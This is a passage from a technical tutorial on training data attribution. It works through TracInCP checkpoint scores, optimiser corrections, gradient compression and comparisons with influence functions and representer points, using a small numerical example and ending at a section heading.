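### Replacing the steps with checkpoints

The first-order formula still needs the parameters at every step. Garima and colleagues trained a network on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 for 270 epochs (passes through the training set) in batches of 1,000, which makes 13,500 steps. TracInCP, the version that they recommend in practice, uses only k checkpoints c₁, …, cₖ from the run:

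TracInCP score of z on t = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(t, cᵢ)·∇L(z, cᵢ),

where ηᵢ is the learning rate in the stretch of training that ends at checkpoint i. For CIFAR-10 they used nine checkpoints.

The derivation assumes that training visits each example exactly once between checkpoints and that the learning rate stays constant in between. It also replaces the gradients at each visit with those at the next checkpoint. Garima and colleagues say that only an approximate version of the lemma requires the single visit. Their CIFAR-10 checkpoints were 30 epochs apart, so training visited each image 30 times between them. Repeated visits change the size of the scores but not their order, provided every image is visited equally often. The order depends much more on whether the gradients at a checkpoint resemble those in the rest of the interval it represents.

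Unequal gaps between checkpoints affect the ranking of training examples, because a checkpoint that represents 1,000 steps should count for more than one that represents 100. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) therefore multiplies each checkpoint's learning rate by the number of steps the checkpoint represents.

TracInCP also removes some of the noise in the ideal score. It evaluates every training example at every checkpoint, regardless of its batch, so identical examples get identical scores. Garima and colleagues consider this an improvement on the ideal definition in one sense, since another run would visit the examples in a different order. The formula can also score an example that was never in the training set, in which case the score estimates how much the test loss would have fallen if training had visited the example at each checkpoint.

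### Two checkpoints for the three-point example

Suppose we save the three-point model at the start, with both weights at zero, and at the solution (1, 1). The residual of the test example is −4 at the start and −1 at the solution. The "product" columns give the dot product of the training and test loss gradients, which is the score per unit of step size.

| Point | Residual at start | Product at start | Residual at solution | Product at solution | TracInCP score, step size 0.1 |
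|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 84 | 1 | −7 | 7.7 |
| B | −4 | 80 | −2 | 10 | 9.0 |
| C | −5 | 40 | −3 | 6 | 4.6 |

For A at the start, the training gradient is (−9, −3) and the test gradient is (−8, −4), so their dot product is 72 + 12 = 84.

The first checkpoint alone gives the ranking A, B, C. The last alone gives B, C, A, and the two together give B, A, C. A goes from strongest proponent to opponent because its residual changes sign. At the start, the model predicts too little for both A and the test example, so a step on A reduces the loss on both. At the solution, it predicts too much for A and still too little for the test example.

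The ranking also depends on the learning rates. A ranks above B whenever the learning rate at the first checkpoint is more than 4.25 times the rate at the second. Many training schedules cut the learning rate by a factor of ten, and a cut of that size between the two checkpoints would put A back in first place.

The scores add up to 21.3, but the test loss falls by only 7.5, from 8 to 0.5. Nearly all of the excess comes from the first checkpoint, because TracInCP uses its large gradients for a stretch of training in which the gradients were shrinking quickly. TracInCP scores are therefore safer for ranking training examples than for estimating how much each one changed the test loss.

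Such reversals also occur in networks that learn in stages. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small two-layer linear network to predict the features of animals and plants. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, the training example for "dog" helped it with "sparrow". Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, the same example made it worse on "sparrow". Lee and colleagues used a different kind of influence estimate, but confirmed the pattern by retraining without individual examples and comparing the losses throughout training. Removing an example for only a short period had the largest effect at the stage where the estimate had peaked.

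### The procedure

1. During training, save the parameters at regular intervals and record the learning rate. For a model trained with Adam, it is worth saving the optimiser's state as well.
2. Choose the checkpoints and the layers whose gradients will count.
3. At each checkpoint, compute and store the loss gradient of every training example separately. An ordinary training step computes only the average over a batch.
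4. Compute the loss gradient of the test example at the same checkpoints. This requires a label. The true label gives the examples that raised or lowered the loss, while the predicted label gives the examples that support what the model predicted.
5. At each checkpoint, take the dot product of the two gradients and multiply it by the learning rate. Add up the results for each training example and sort.

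The choice of layers depends mainly on memory. Garima and colleagues used all the parameters for MNIST but only the last layer for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Leaving out the lower layers can change the ranking, as it can for influence functions.

### Which checkpoints to use

The best checkpoints come from periods when the loss is falling steadily. Once the loss has flattened, its gradients are small and add little to the scores. Garima and colleagues tested this on MNIST by comparing TracInCP scores for 100 test images with the full first-order scores, which use every training step. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full scores better than the last checkpoint did. Adding checkpoints improved the match, especially if they came from periods when the loss was falling quickly. The test did not measure how well the scores predict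 the effect of removing a training example.

The highest-scoring examples also differ between checkpoints. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with deliberately wrong labels, Garima and colleagues ranked the training images by self-influence, the score of an example on its own loss, and counted the mislabelled images in the top 10 per cent. These included more deer and frogs at epoch 30 and more trucks at epoch 150. They think this is because the network learns different classes at different times. A user who keeps only one checkpoint may therefore miss whole groups of examples.

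Practice varies a good deal:

- *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) picks three checkpoints where the validation loss has dropped substantially. This avoids both the noisy gradients at the start and the flat period at the end.
- *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) uses the last ten checkpoints by default.
- *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) runs TracIn on the final checkpoint alone to save computation.

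The MNIST result counts against using only the final checkpoint. In the three-point example, doing so means computing the score only at the solution, where A is an opponent. A weak result for TracIn in a comparison may therefore be due more to the checkpoints than to the method. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) warns that TracInCP can deviate considerably from the ideal score and that its results depend heavily on the checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also lists using a few selected checkpoints as a possible source of error.

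The learning-rate weights seem to matter less. On CIFAR-10, Garima and colleagues found about as many wrong labels when they weighted all checkpoints equally, although the learning rate fell by a factor of a thousand during training. They take this as support for leaving the learning rate out. But finding wrong labels is a coarse test, since a mislabelled image only needs to be near the top of the list. The order of the top few proponents for one prediction could be more sensitive to the weights, as it is in the three-point example.

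### Momentum and Adam

The parameter change equals −ηₛ∇L(zₛ, θₛ) only for plain SGD. Most networks today are trained with momentum or with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. The first-order approximation still works for small steps from any optimiser, but momentum and Adam need a different formula for the step.

With momentum, each step follows a decaying sum of past gradients. An example's gradient moves the parameters by η times itself at the step that uses it, then by βη, β²η and so on, where β is the momentum constant. These movements add up to η/(1 − β) times the gradient, which is ten times the movement without momentum when β = 0.9. If the test gradient hardly changes over those few dozen steps, every score grows by the same factor and the ranking doesn't change. Hammoudeh and Lowd say that the formula would have to change significantly to match momentum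 and Adam, but for momentum the change matters more for the size of the scores than for their order.

Adam is a bigger problem. It also uses momentum, but it then divides the step for each parameter j by √vⱼ, where vⱼ is a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. Parameters with small gradients therefore move further than they would under SGD. If gᵢⱼ and gₜⱼ are the entries of the training and test gradients for parameter j, the product at each step becomes

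Σⱼ gᵢⱼ gₜⱼ / √vⱼ,

apart from a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero.

Accounting for Adam's rescaling of the gradient can change the ranking even at a single checkpoint. In the three-point example, the average gradient at the start is (−7, −3), so Adam divides the two coordinates by 7 and 3 on its first step. The products for A, B and C change from 84, 80 and 40 to 14.3, 8.4 and 13.3. C moves ahead of B because C's gradient lies entirely in the second coordinate, where the divisor is smaller.

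*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) builds this correction into a method for choosing training data for language models. It replaces the training gradient with the step Adam would take on the example, using running averages from a short warm-up run. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for data attribution, points out two practical difficulties. The exact correction has to happen during training, because it needs the optimiser's state at the step that used the example. It also has to come before any compression that mixes parameters together, because each parameter has its own divisor.

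Holding the divisors fixed at each checkpoint avoids the second difficulty, because dividing the test gradient by √vⱼ then gives the same sum as dividing the training gradient. A user can therefore store compressed training gradients without the correction and apply it to the test gradient before compressing it. This ignores the training example's own effect on vⱼ, but with Adam's usual settings one step contributes only a thousandth of the running average.

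Garima and colleagues expected the practical formula to stay the same for other optimisers, and they applied it unchanged to a house-price network trained with Adam. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, tested SGD-based scores at single steps of an Adam run. These scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the true effect on the loss, compared with 0.999 for scores based on Adam's own update. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found larger gaps over whole training runs, although they tested a relative of TracIn that also follows each example's effect through the later steps. Even for SGD, TracIn's sum is exact only to first order, although *OptiSelect* (2026) describes it as exact.

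### The product trick for linear layers

For a linear layer, the dot products are much quicker to compute, because the gradient of the weights is the product δxᵀ that K-FAC also relies on, with x for the layer's input and δ for the derivatives of the loss at its outputs. The dot product of two such gradients is

(δ·δ′)(x·x′).

A layer with n inputs and m outputs has mn weights, but this formula takes only about m + n multiplications and never forms the gradient. The last layer of the ResNet-50 that Garima and colleagues used for ImageNet has 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs, so the formula replaces about 2 million multiplications with about 3,000. If the layer has a bias, appending a 1 to x accounts for it.

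In the last layer, x is the vector of last-layer features and δ holds the residuals, so the computation needs no backpropagation. The three-point model has only this layer, so the same calculation applies. At the start, the product for A is its residual times the test residual, (−3) × (−4) = 12, times the feature product of 7, which again gives 84.

The trick is less effective in layers that process many positions, such as the words of a text. There, the gradient is a sum of products δxᵀ, one for each position, and the dot product of two gradients involves every pair of positions. Adam's divisors also break the formula, because dividing each entry of δxᵀ by a different number leaves a matrix that is no longer the product of two vectors. Ding and colleagues avoid this problem with a linear approximation to Adam's update. This let them score the training examples of a small GPT-2 model during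 training at 95 per cent of the normal training speed.

### Random projection and lookup

For layers with too many weights, random projection compresses each gradient into a short vector. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe drawing the entries of a matrix G, which has d rows and one column per parameter, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Multiplying a gradient g by G gives the compressed vector Gg, which has d entries. On average over the choice of G, the dot product of two compressed gradients equals the dot product of the originals.

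The error of a single estimate is about 1/√d times the product of the two gradients' lengths. With d = 1,472, the size Garima and colleagues used for ImageNet, the error is about 2.6 per cent of that product. The scores of training examples whose gradients are nearly at right angles to the test gradient are therefore mostly noise, but the strongest proponents and opponents should still stand out. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* draws a new random matrix for each checkpoint, so errors at different checkpoints partly cancel.

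For a linear layer, it is quicker to compress δ and x separately with two small random matrices and multiply the results. The estimates are still right on average, but they can be much noisier. With 32 numbers for δ and 46 for x, which makes 1,472 products, the error for two identical gradients is about 33 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for an ordinary projection of the same size. Comparing the top-ranked examples from two random draws would show whether this noise matters for a given ranking.

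Once the gradients are short vectors, Garima and colleagues suggest joining each training example's vectors from all the checkpoints into one long vector. If the user does the same for the test example, multiplying each checkpoint's part by its learning rate, the dot product of the two long vectors is the TracInCP score. Approximate nearest-neighbour search can then find the highest scores without comparing the test example with every training example. The search has to maximise the dot product instead of minimising distance, because a training example with a large gradient can have a high score and still be far from the test example. Searching with the negated test vector finds the opponents.

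### Storage for ImageNet

The ImageNet experiment shows how much space this takes. Garima and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs on 1.28 million images and used the checkpoints from epochs 30, 60 and 90. They projected the last-layer gradients to 1,472 numbers. They do not say whether this is the size for each checkpoint or for all three together, but 1,472 is not divisible by three, which suggests the former. The total is then

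1.28 million × 3 × 1,472 × 4 bytes ≈ 23 GB

in 32-bit numbers. If 1,472 were the combined size, it would be about 7.5 GB.

| What to store for each image and checkpoint | Numbers | Total for three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Full last-layer gradient | 2,048,000 | 31 TB |
| The two vectors δ and x | 3,048 | 47 GB |
| Random projection | 1,472 | 23 GB |

Most of the saving comes from the product trick, which gives exact scores. The projection only halves what is left and adds noise. It is useful mainly because it turns each gradient into a single short vector that search software can index. Even without such software, scoring all 1.28 million images against one test image takes about 5.7 billion multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in well under a second.

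Computing the stored vectors takes one forward pass through the training set per checkpoint, or three in total, compared with 90 forward and backward passes for training. Using gradients from all layers would also require backpropagation in each pass, and the gradients would be far too large to store without projection.

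## Why the rankings agree or differ

At the solution of the three-point example, representer points and TracIn both rank the points B, C, A, while influence functions and exact removal both rank them C, B, A. In the last layer, the scores from representer points, TracIn and influence functions all contain the same training residual. The rankings differ because representer points and TracIn measure similarity in the same way, without the Hessian, while influence functions use the Hessian to measure it.

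### Three terms in every score

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, write each score as the product of a training term, a similarity and a test term. With one output, the last-layer loss gradient is the residual times the features, which is eᵢfᵢ for training example i and eₜfₜ for the test example. Substituting these gradients into the three formulas gives the following terms.

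| Method | Training term | Similarity | Test term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representer points | −eᵢ/(2λn) | fᵢ·fₜ | 1 |
| TracIn, one checkpoint | ηeᵢ | fᵢ·fₜ | eₜ |
| Influence functions | eᵢ | fᵢᵀH⁻¹fₜ | eₜ |

For a fixed test example, the test term is the same for every training example, so it can change only the scale and the sign of the scores. The first two rows therefore give

TracIn score = −2λnηeₜ × representer value.

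TracIn ranks the training points in the same order as the representer values when the test prediction is too low (eₜ < 0), and in the reverse order when it is too high, because raising the output then raises the loss. In the three-point example, 2λn is 3 and eₜ is −1, so with a step size of 1 the TracIn scores (−7, 10 and 6) are three times the representer values (−7/3, 10/3 and 2). If the test label were 2 instead of 4, TracIn would rank the points A, C, B.

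This equivalence requires both methods to use the same last layer and the same residuals. In practice, representer points use a refitted layer, while TracIn uses the original trained layer. Refitting to the network's own outputs also replaces the residuals with different quantities, which is why A ranked first in the three-point example. A difference between the two rankings may therefore come from the refit alone.

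### How the inverse Hessian changes the similarity

Influence functions use the same residuals as TracIn but pass the similarity through H⁻¹.

| Point | Residual | fᵢ·fₜ | fᵢᵀH⁻¹fₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 | 1.19 |
| B | −2 | 5 | 0.52 |
| C | −3 | 2 | 0.67 |

B resembles the test example because both have a large first feature, which contributes 6 to the plain dot product, while the second feature subtracts 1. The inverse Hessian divides the 6 by 7 and the 1 by 3, which leaves 0.52. C's first feature is zero, so its similarity shrinks only by a factor of 3. C also has the larger residual, which puts it well ahead of B.

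The division accounts for redundancy in the training data. A and B have the same first feature, so if B is removed, A still limits how far the first weight can move. C supplies two thirds of the data's curvature for the second weight, and the other points can't make up for that if C is removed. The plain dot product measures how closely one training example matches the test example, without accounting for the rest of the training set.

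For a linear model with squared loss, exact removal uses this same similarity. If the remaining losses keep their factor 1/n, removing example i changes the output on the test example by

eᵢ / (n − fᵢᵀH⁻¹fᵢ) × fᵢᵀH⁻¹fₜ.

For A, B and C this gives 0.86, −0.76 and −1.20. The influence function has n in the denominator where exact removal has n − fᵢᵀH⁻¹fᵢ, and the difference is usually small with thousands of training examples. So in this model the influence function's similarity term is exact, and its error is in the training term. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analyse a formula with the same correction for other losses. They show that the formula's error is negligible for large n once the model is linear in its parameters.

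The two similarities rank the training examples in the same order for every test example if H is a multiple of the identity matrix, that is, if the objective curves equally in all directions. The more the curvature varies between directions, the more the rankings can differ.

### Several classes

A classifier with several classes has a vector of residuals δ, with one entry per class. The last-layer TracIn score at one checkpoint is then η(δᵢ·δₜ)(fᵢ·fₜ), while the representer value for class j is −δᵢⱼ(fᵢ·fₜ)/(2λn). Up to a positive constant factor, the TracIn score is therefore a weighted sum of the representer values over all classes, with weight −δₜⱼ for class j. With softmax, this weight is 1 − pⱼ if j is the test example's true class and −pⱼ otherwise, where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j for the test example.

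With two classes, the two residuals of an example are equal and opposite, so TracIn always gives the same order as the representer values for the true class. With three or more classes, the orders can differ. Suppose a network gives a test image of a cat the probabilities 0.6 for cat, 0.39 for dog and 0.01 for truck. The table compares two training images whose features are equally similar to the test image's, and omits constants.

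| Training image | Residuals for cat, dog, truck | Representer value for cat | TracIn score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.3, −0.3, 0 | −0.3 | −0.24 |
| Truck | 0.4, 0, −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.16 |

The truck example lowers the cat score more than the dog example does, but the dog example is the stronger opponent because it also raises the score of the main alternative to cat for this test image. The representer values for cat alone don't show this effect.

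Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, extend the decomposition to all layers and any number of outputs. The training and test terms become vectors, and the similarity becomes the matrix

JₜRJᵢᵀ.

Each J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and R describes how the parameters respond to the gradient of one training example. R is η times the identity for a single gradient step and H⁻¹ for influence functions. In the last layer, TracIn's matrix is the dot product of the two examples' features times the identity, so each class of the training example interacts only with the same class of the test example. The inverse Hessian also mixes classes, because raising one softmax probability lowers the others.

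### Several checkpoints

With several checkpoints, TracInCP adds up one such product per checkpoint. If training changes only the last layer, the features stay fixed and the score is

(fᵢ·fₜ) Σ η eᵢeₜ, summed over the checkpoints, with the residuals taken at each one.

For A, this gives 7 × 0.1 × (12 − 1) = 7.7. The similarity hasn't changed, but the training term is now a weighted sum of past residuals, and the weights depend on the test example. An example that the network learned early can have a large residual at the first checkpoint and almost none at the end. It then gets a high TracInCP score, although its representer value and influence score are close to zero.

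When the lower layers also train, the feature products change between checkpoints. Two images may have similar features at epoch 30 and quite different ones at epoch 90. TracIn's sum then has no single similarity that a user could compare with the one in the other methods.

### Damping moves influence functions towards TracIn

Damping evens out the curvatures that separate influence functions from TracIn. Add damping d to both diagonal entries of diag(7, 3). The influence scores become

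- 12/(7 + d) − 2/(3 + d) for B,
- 6/(3 + d) for C.

B moves ahead of C when 12/(7 + d) > 8/(3 + d), which is when d > 5. A's score is negative for any positive d, so the full order is then B, C, A, the same order that the two methods without the Hessian give. As d grows further, the damped inverse approaches 1/d times the identity, and the influence ranking matches that of TracIn at the final checkpoint.

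The damping of 0.01 that Koh and Liang used would change almost nothing here. But in a deep network, the same damping can be large compared with the curvature in most directions and smaller than the curvature only in a few steep ones. The influence function then weights the flat directions almost equally, as TracIn does, and corrects for curvature only in the steep ones.

### Training time has a similar effect

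Damping looks like a numerical repair, but it also approximates the effect of limited training. Start at the minimum of a quadratic loss, give one training example a little extra weight ε, and run T more steps of gradient descent. Take one direction with curvature h, and let g be the part of the example's gradient that lies in that direction. To first order in ε, the shift s of the parameters follows

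sₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)sₖ − ηεg, starting from s₀ = 0.

Each step adds a push of −ηεg. It also shrinks the existing shift by the factor 1 − ηh, because the shift has raised the objective and gradient descent pulls the parameters back. Adding up what is left of all the pushes gives a geometric series:

s_T = −εgη[1 + (1 − ηh) + … + (1 − ηh)ᵀ⁻¹] = −εg × (1 − (1 − ηh)ᵀ)/h.

As long as ηh lies between 0 and 2, (1 − ηh)^T vanishes for large T and the weight on g tends to 1/h, the weight in the influence function. TracIn adds the contributions from each step without shrinking them, so its weight is ηT in every direction. This is close to the actual weight after T steps only while ηhT is small.

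The table shows the weights for the three-point example with a step size of 0.1, and the scores that B and C get from the exact weights.

| Steps | Exact weight, curvature 7 | Exact weight, curvature 3 | TracIn weight | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.3 | 1.23 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 1.07 | 1.94 |
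| No limit | 0.14 | 0.33 | No limit | 1.05 | 2.00 |

After one step, TracIn's weights are identical to the exact weights. C overtakes B at the third step because the second weight is still changing when the first has nearly converged.

Bae, Lin and colleagues, in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, derive a similar weight for stochastic gradient descent, as part of a method called SOURCE. They treat the average gradient and Hessian as constant over a stretch of training and get

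(1 − exp(−ηTh))/h.

They also point out that the damped inverse 1/(h + d) behaves similarly if d = 1/(ηT). Both weights are close to 1/h in steep directions and to ηT in flat ones. The match is only rough, however. For two steps of size 0.1, the matching damping is 5, at which B and C tie, but with the exact weights B is still ahead after two steps.

The damping can be set from the training run as 1/(learning rate × number of steps). For 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, that is 0.01. For a short fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps at 0.00001, it is 100, and an influence function with that damping weights gradients as TracIn does in any direction with curvature well below 100. This rule is for SGD. Adam rescales each parameter, so the learning rate alone doesn't determine how far the parameters move. Without this damping, influence functions overestimate an example's effect in flat directions,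 where training stopped long before reaching the minimum.

TracIn's equal weights are a mistake only if the goal is to predict the effect of removing an example. Garima and colleagues describe influence functions as imitating the effect of dropping an example and retraining, whereas TracIn measures how the test loss changed over training. If a step on an example lowers the test loss, TracIn counts the drop even if later steps undo it. The influence function counts only the effect that would remain after training had settled.

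### Explaining the loss or the output

The test term also determines whether a method can rank training examples for a confident prediction. In 2018, Yeh and colleagues found that the influence scores were all zero for more than 300 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, probably because the test loss was flat. For roughly another 200, the largest score was between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻²⁸, small enough for rounding errors to change the order. TracIn has the same problem at a late checkpoint because it uses the same test term.

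Applying the influence function to the raw output would probably remove the zero scores, because the test term would then be 1, as it is for representer points. The other test images got nonzero scores from the same training gradients, which suggests that the zeros came from the test term.

It may not help if the training residuals vanish too. Yeh and colleagues also trained a small network on two well-separated groups of points in the plane, and again every influence score was zero for the test point they show. Representer values still picked out training points near the boundary between the groups. This may be partly because the refit includes a penalty. At the refitted solution, the average of eᵢfᵢ equals −2λw, so the training residuals can't all be zero unless the weights are zero. A fairer comparison would also compute the influence function on the refitted layer.

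In a classifier with many classes, switching from the loss to the raw score of the true class also changes the ranking. Li and colleagues measured this change for a logistic regression on FashionMNIST (small images of clothes in ten classes) and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They took one gradient step on each training example and ranked the examples twice, by the change in the test loss and by the change in the class score. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.408 on FashionMNIST and 0.501 on CIFAR-10. The two rankings therefore disagreed on about 30 per cent of the pairs on FashionMNIST and 25 per cent on CIFAR-10.

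The log-odds of the true class, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its predicted probability, is a better choice than the loss. Its gradient is the loss gradient divided by −(1 − p). For a given test example, this divisor is the same for every training example, so the order of proponents and opponents stays the same, but the gradient no longer vanishes as p approaches 1. The log-odds should be computed directly from the class scores, since a computer may round p to 1. Li and colleagues found that a measure they call the soft margin ranked the training examples exactly as the loss did. Bae and colleagues also use a margin instead of the loss for classification tasks.

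### Axioms for importance times similarity

All these scores contain a training term and a similarity. Tsai and colleagues use a set of axioms to answer whether a good score must have this form. We write φ(i→t) for the score of training example i on test example t.

- **Continuity:** a very small change in the test input changes the score only slightly.
- **Self-explanation:** if an example's score on itself is zero, its score on everything else is zero.
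- **Symmetric zero:** if two examples both have nonzero scores on themselves and φ(i→j) is zero, then φ(j→i) is zero.
- **Symmetric cycle:** the product of the scores around any loop of training examples is the same in both directions. For three examples, φ(1→2)φ(2→3)φ(3→1) = φ(3→2)φ(2→1)φ(1→3).
- **Irreducibility:** for any set of training examples, the matrix of their scores on one another has a determinant of at least zero.

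By their theorem, a score satisfies these five axioms exactly when φ(i→t) = αᵢK(i, t). The global importance αᵢ depends only on training example i, and K is a positive-definite kernel, a similarity that behaves like a dot product between feature vectors. Scores of this form satisfy the cycle axiom because multiplying them around a loop gives the same product in both directions, since each product contains each αᵢ once and K is symmetric.

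The theorem as stated holds in both directions only if no importance αᵢ is negative. For a set with one example, irreducibility requires that example's score on itself to be at least zero. Point A's representer value on itself is −1/3 × 10, so representer points break this axiom even though they have the required form.

A sixth axiom, efficiency, requires the scores to add up to the model's output. Representer values satisfy it after an exact refit. Influence functions for the output have the required form, with fᵢᵀH⁻¹fₜ as the kernel in the last layer, but their scores need not sum to the output. In the three-point example, influence scores with the same constant factor as the representer values sum to 0.62, while the prediction is 3. Tsai and colleagues can approximate efficiency with any kernel by fitting the importances so that the scores' sum matches the output as closely as that kernel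 allows. They treat TracIn as an extension of the form, with a different kernel and set of importances at each checkpoint.

The axioms don't determine whether B or C should rank first, because both the plain feature product and the product through H⁻¹ are valid kernels. Efficiency is a reason to prefer representer values only if the goal is to divide a prediction into shares. The effects of exact removal don't add up to the prediction, so a score that predicts those effects need not satisfy efficiency.

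### Measured agreement

The formulas show where the rankings can differ, but how much they differ depends on the model. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, compared the rankings on two text tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). They fine-tuned the language model BERT for each task and computed rank correlations over 100 test examples and 500 training examples. One method, which they call GD, multiplies the training and test loss gradients of the finished model. This is TracIn with only the final checkpoint, as noted in *dattri* (2024), a paper on a data attribution library.

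GD and influence functions ranked examples similarly on both tasks, and their top 10 and top 50 lists overlapped heavily. Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude that useful rankings may not require the Hessian. Rankings based on feature similarity alone, without residuals, correlated only modestly with either method. Influence functions computed over the top five layers gave similar rankings to those computed over the last layer.

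Agreement between the GD and influence-function rankings should be read with caution, partly because both methods use the training residual. If a few residuals are far larger than the rest, the two methods can rank the same examples at the top even if the similarities they compute have little in common. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report that the same high-loss training examples dominated the influence rankings for many different test examples.

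The other reason is that the inverse was approximated using LiSSA with a large scaling factor, which corresponds to a small α in its series. After T terms, the series gives a direction with curvature h a weight of (1 − (1 − αh)ᵀ)/h, the same as after T training steps with step size α. If the series stops early, this weight is close to αT in every direction, so the supposed influence function is nearly GD. High agreement may therefore mean that the inverse hadn't converged, so it doesn't prove that the Hessian is unimportant.

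When Li and colleagues computed the inverse-Hessian response accurately, its ranking showed almost no agreement with that of a single gradient step. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.043 on FashionMNIST and 0.058 on CIFAR-10 (0 means no relation). The FashionMNIST result is more reliable because it comes from a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which has a unique minimum, so the influence function's assumptions hold. Rankings after five gradient steps were still close to those after one, which fits the training-time formula because the weights have hardly begun to separate after so few small steps.

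The original representer method can also disagree sharply with influence functions in image networks. In the lists by Sui and colleagues, the two methods shared one image out of 24. They agreed more in Yeh and colleagues' 2018 comparison on CIFAR-10, where both rated dogs as helpful and horses as harmful for one test image. But agreement about classes is a weak test, because the sign of the residual already separates examples of the true class from the others.

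*TRAK* (2023) compares rankings with datamodels, which are linear models that predict a network's output from the list of examples in its training set. Fitting them requires retraining the network on many random subsets. The paper's own method, also called TRAK, is a fast approximation to influence functions that compresses gradients by random projection. On CIFAR-10, its scores correlated with the datamodel weights, while those of TracIn and ordinary influence functions did not. Agreement between TracIn and influence functions is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

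Even TRAK preserves only part of the ranking. Tong and colleagues prove that, for models with fewer parameters than training examples, TRAK's error can be as large as the effect it estimates. TRAK can still separate training examples with a large effect from those with a small one if the projection keeps enough dimensions. In a simulated task with three classes and 200 parameters, they compared each example's effect on its own prediction with its effect on unrelated predictions. The 5th percentile of the effects on an example's own prediction was 1.66 times the 95th percentile of the effects on unrelated predictions. For TRAK's scores, this ratio was 1.42 when gradients were projected to 150 dimensions. It fell to 0.89 with 50 dimensions and 0.42 with 20, so the two groups overlapped.

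Inverting a matrix of compressed gradients causes the loss of separation because it shrinks large scores more than small ones. TracIn uses plain dot products, which random projection preserves on average, so compression adds noise to its ranking without this distortion.

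## Tests on finding wrong labels

Comparing two rankings that disagree can't show which is right, so researchers test each one on labels they know are wrong. They change some of the training labels, train a model, rank all the training examples, and count how many of the changed ones appear early in the list. A random order would put about 20 per cent of the wrong labels in the first 20 per cent of the list. Koh and Liang used this test for influence functions, and later papers applied it to representer points and TracIn.

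The test involves no separate test example. It ranks the training examples by self-influence, the score of each example on its own loss.

### Why a wrong label has high self-influence

Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog". The other cats in the training set pull its prediction towards "cat", and little except the photograph itself pulls it towards "dog". A correctly labelled cat has many similar examples that support its label, so its loss depends much less on whether it is in the training set. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) gives the same explanation and adds that outliers behave like mislabelled examples.

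At a single checkpoint, TracIn's self-influence is the learning rate times the squared length of the loss gradient, η‖∇L(z)‖². For influence functions, it is ∇L(z)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z). In a last layer with one output, these become

ηe²(f·f) and e² fᵀH⁻¹f,

where e is the example's residual and f its last-layer features. Both grow with the square of the residual, so a wrong label stands out as long as the model still predicts something else. Once the model has learned the wrong label, the residual is close to zero and so is the self-influence.

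### Representer points and influence functions in 2018

Yeh and colleagues ran the test on a logistic regression that separated automobiles from horses in CIFAR-10. They flipped 40 per cent of the labels, which left the model with a test accuracy of only 55 per cent. For each method, they simulated a user who checked the training examples in the order the method gave and corrected the wrong labels, and then they retrained the model. They averaged the results over five random splits of the data and used the same L2 penalty for every method.

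"Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks" ranked training examples by the absolute value of the representer coefficient αᵢ for each example's labelled class. This ranking found as many wrong labels as influence functions did, and correcting them gave higher test accuracy than correcting those found by influence functions. Both methods did better than checking examples at random.

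The difference in accuracy must come from which labels the user corrected, since the number of corrected labels was the same and a logistic regression with an L2 penalty has only one solution. One possible reason is that the factor fᵀH⁻¹f moves images with unusual features up the influence list. Correcting the label of an unusual image probably improves predictions on fewer test images than correcting that of a typical one.

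### The representer list is a ranking by training loss

For a softmax layer with cross-entropy loss, the residual for the labelled class is p − 1, where p is the predicted probability of that class. The size of the coefficient is therefore

|αᵢ| = (1 − p)/(2λn),

while the training loss is −log p. Both fall as p rises, and 2λn is the same for every example, so sorting by |αᵢ| gives exactly the same order as sorting by the training loss of the refitted model. A logistic regression with two classes works the same way.

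The 2018 test therefore compared influence functions with plain training loss. Computing the loss takes one forward pass per example and doesn't require the representer theorem or any products of features. The loss did at least as well as influence functions, so a method can do well on this test with very little information. The loss probably did well partly because a logistic regression with a penalty cannot easily fit thousands of randomly flipped labels, so most of them would have kept a high loss.

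TracIn is also close to a ranking by loss when it uses a single checkpoint and only the last layer. If there are K classes and the model gives an example's label probability p, the squared length of the residual vector lies between (1 − p)² × K/(K − 1) and 2(1 − p)². For ten classes, that is between 1.11 and 2 times (1 − p)², so this term differs by a factor of at most 1.8 between two examples with the same loss. Their scores can otherwise differ only because of the squared length of their features.

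### TracIn against both methods in 2020

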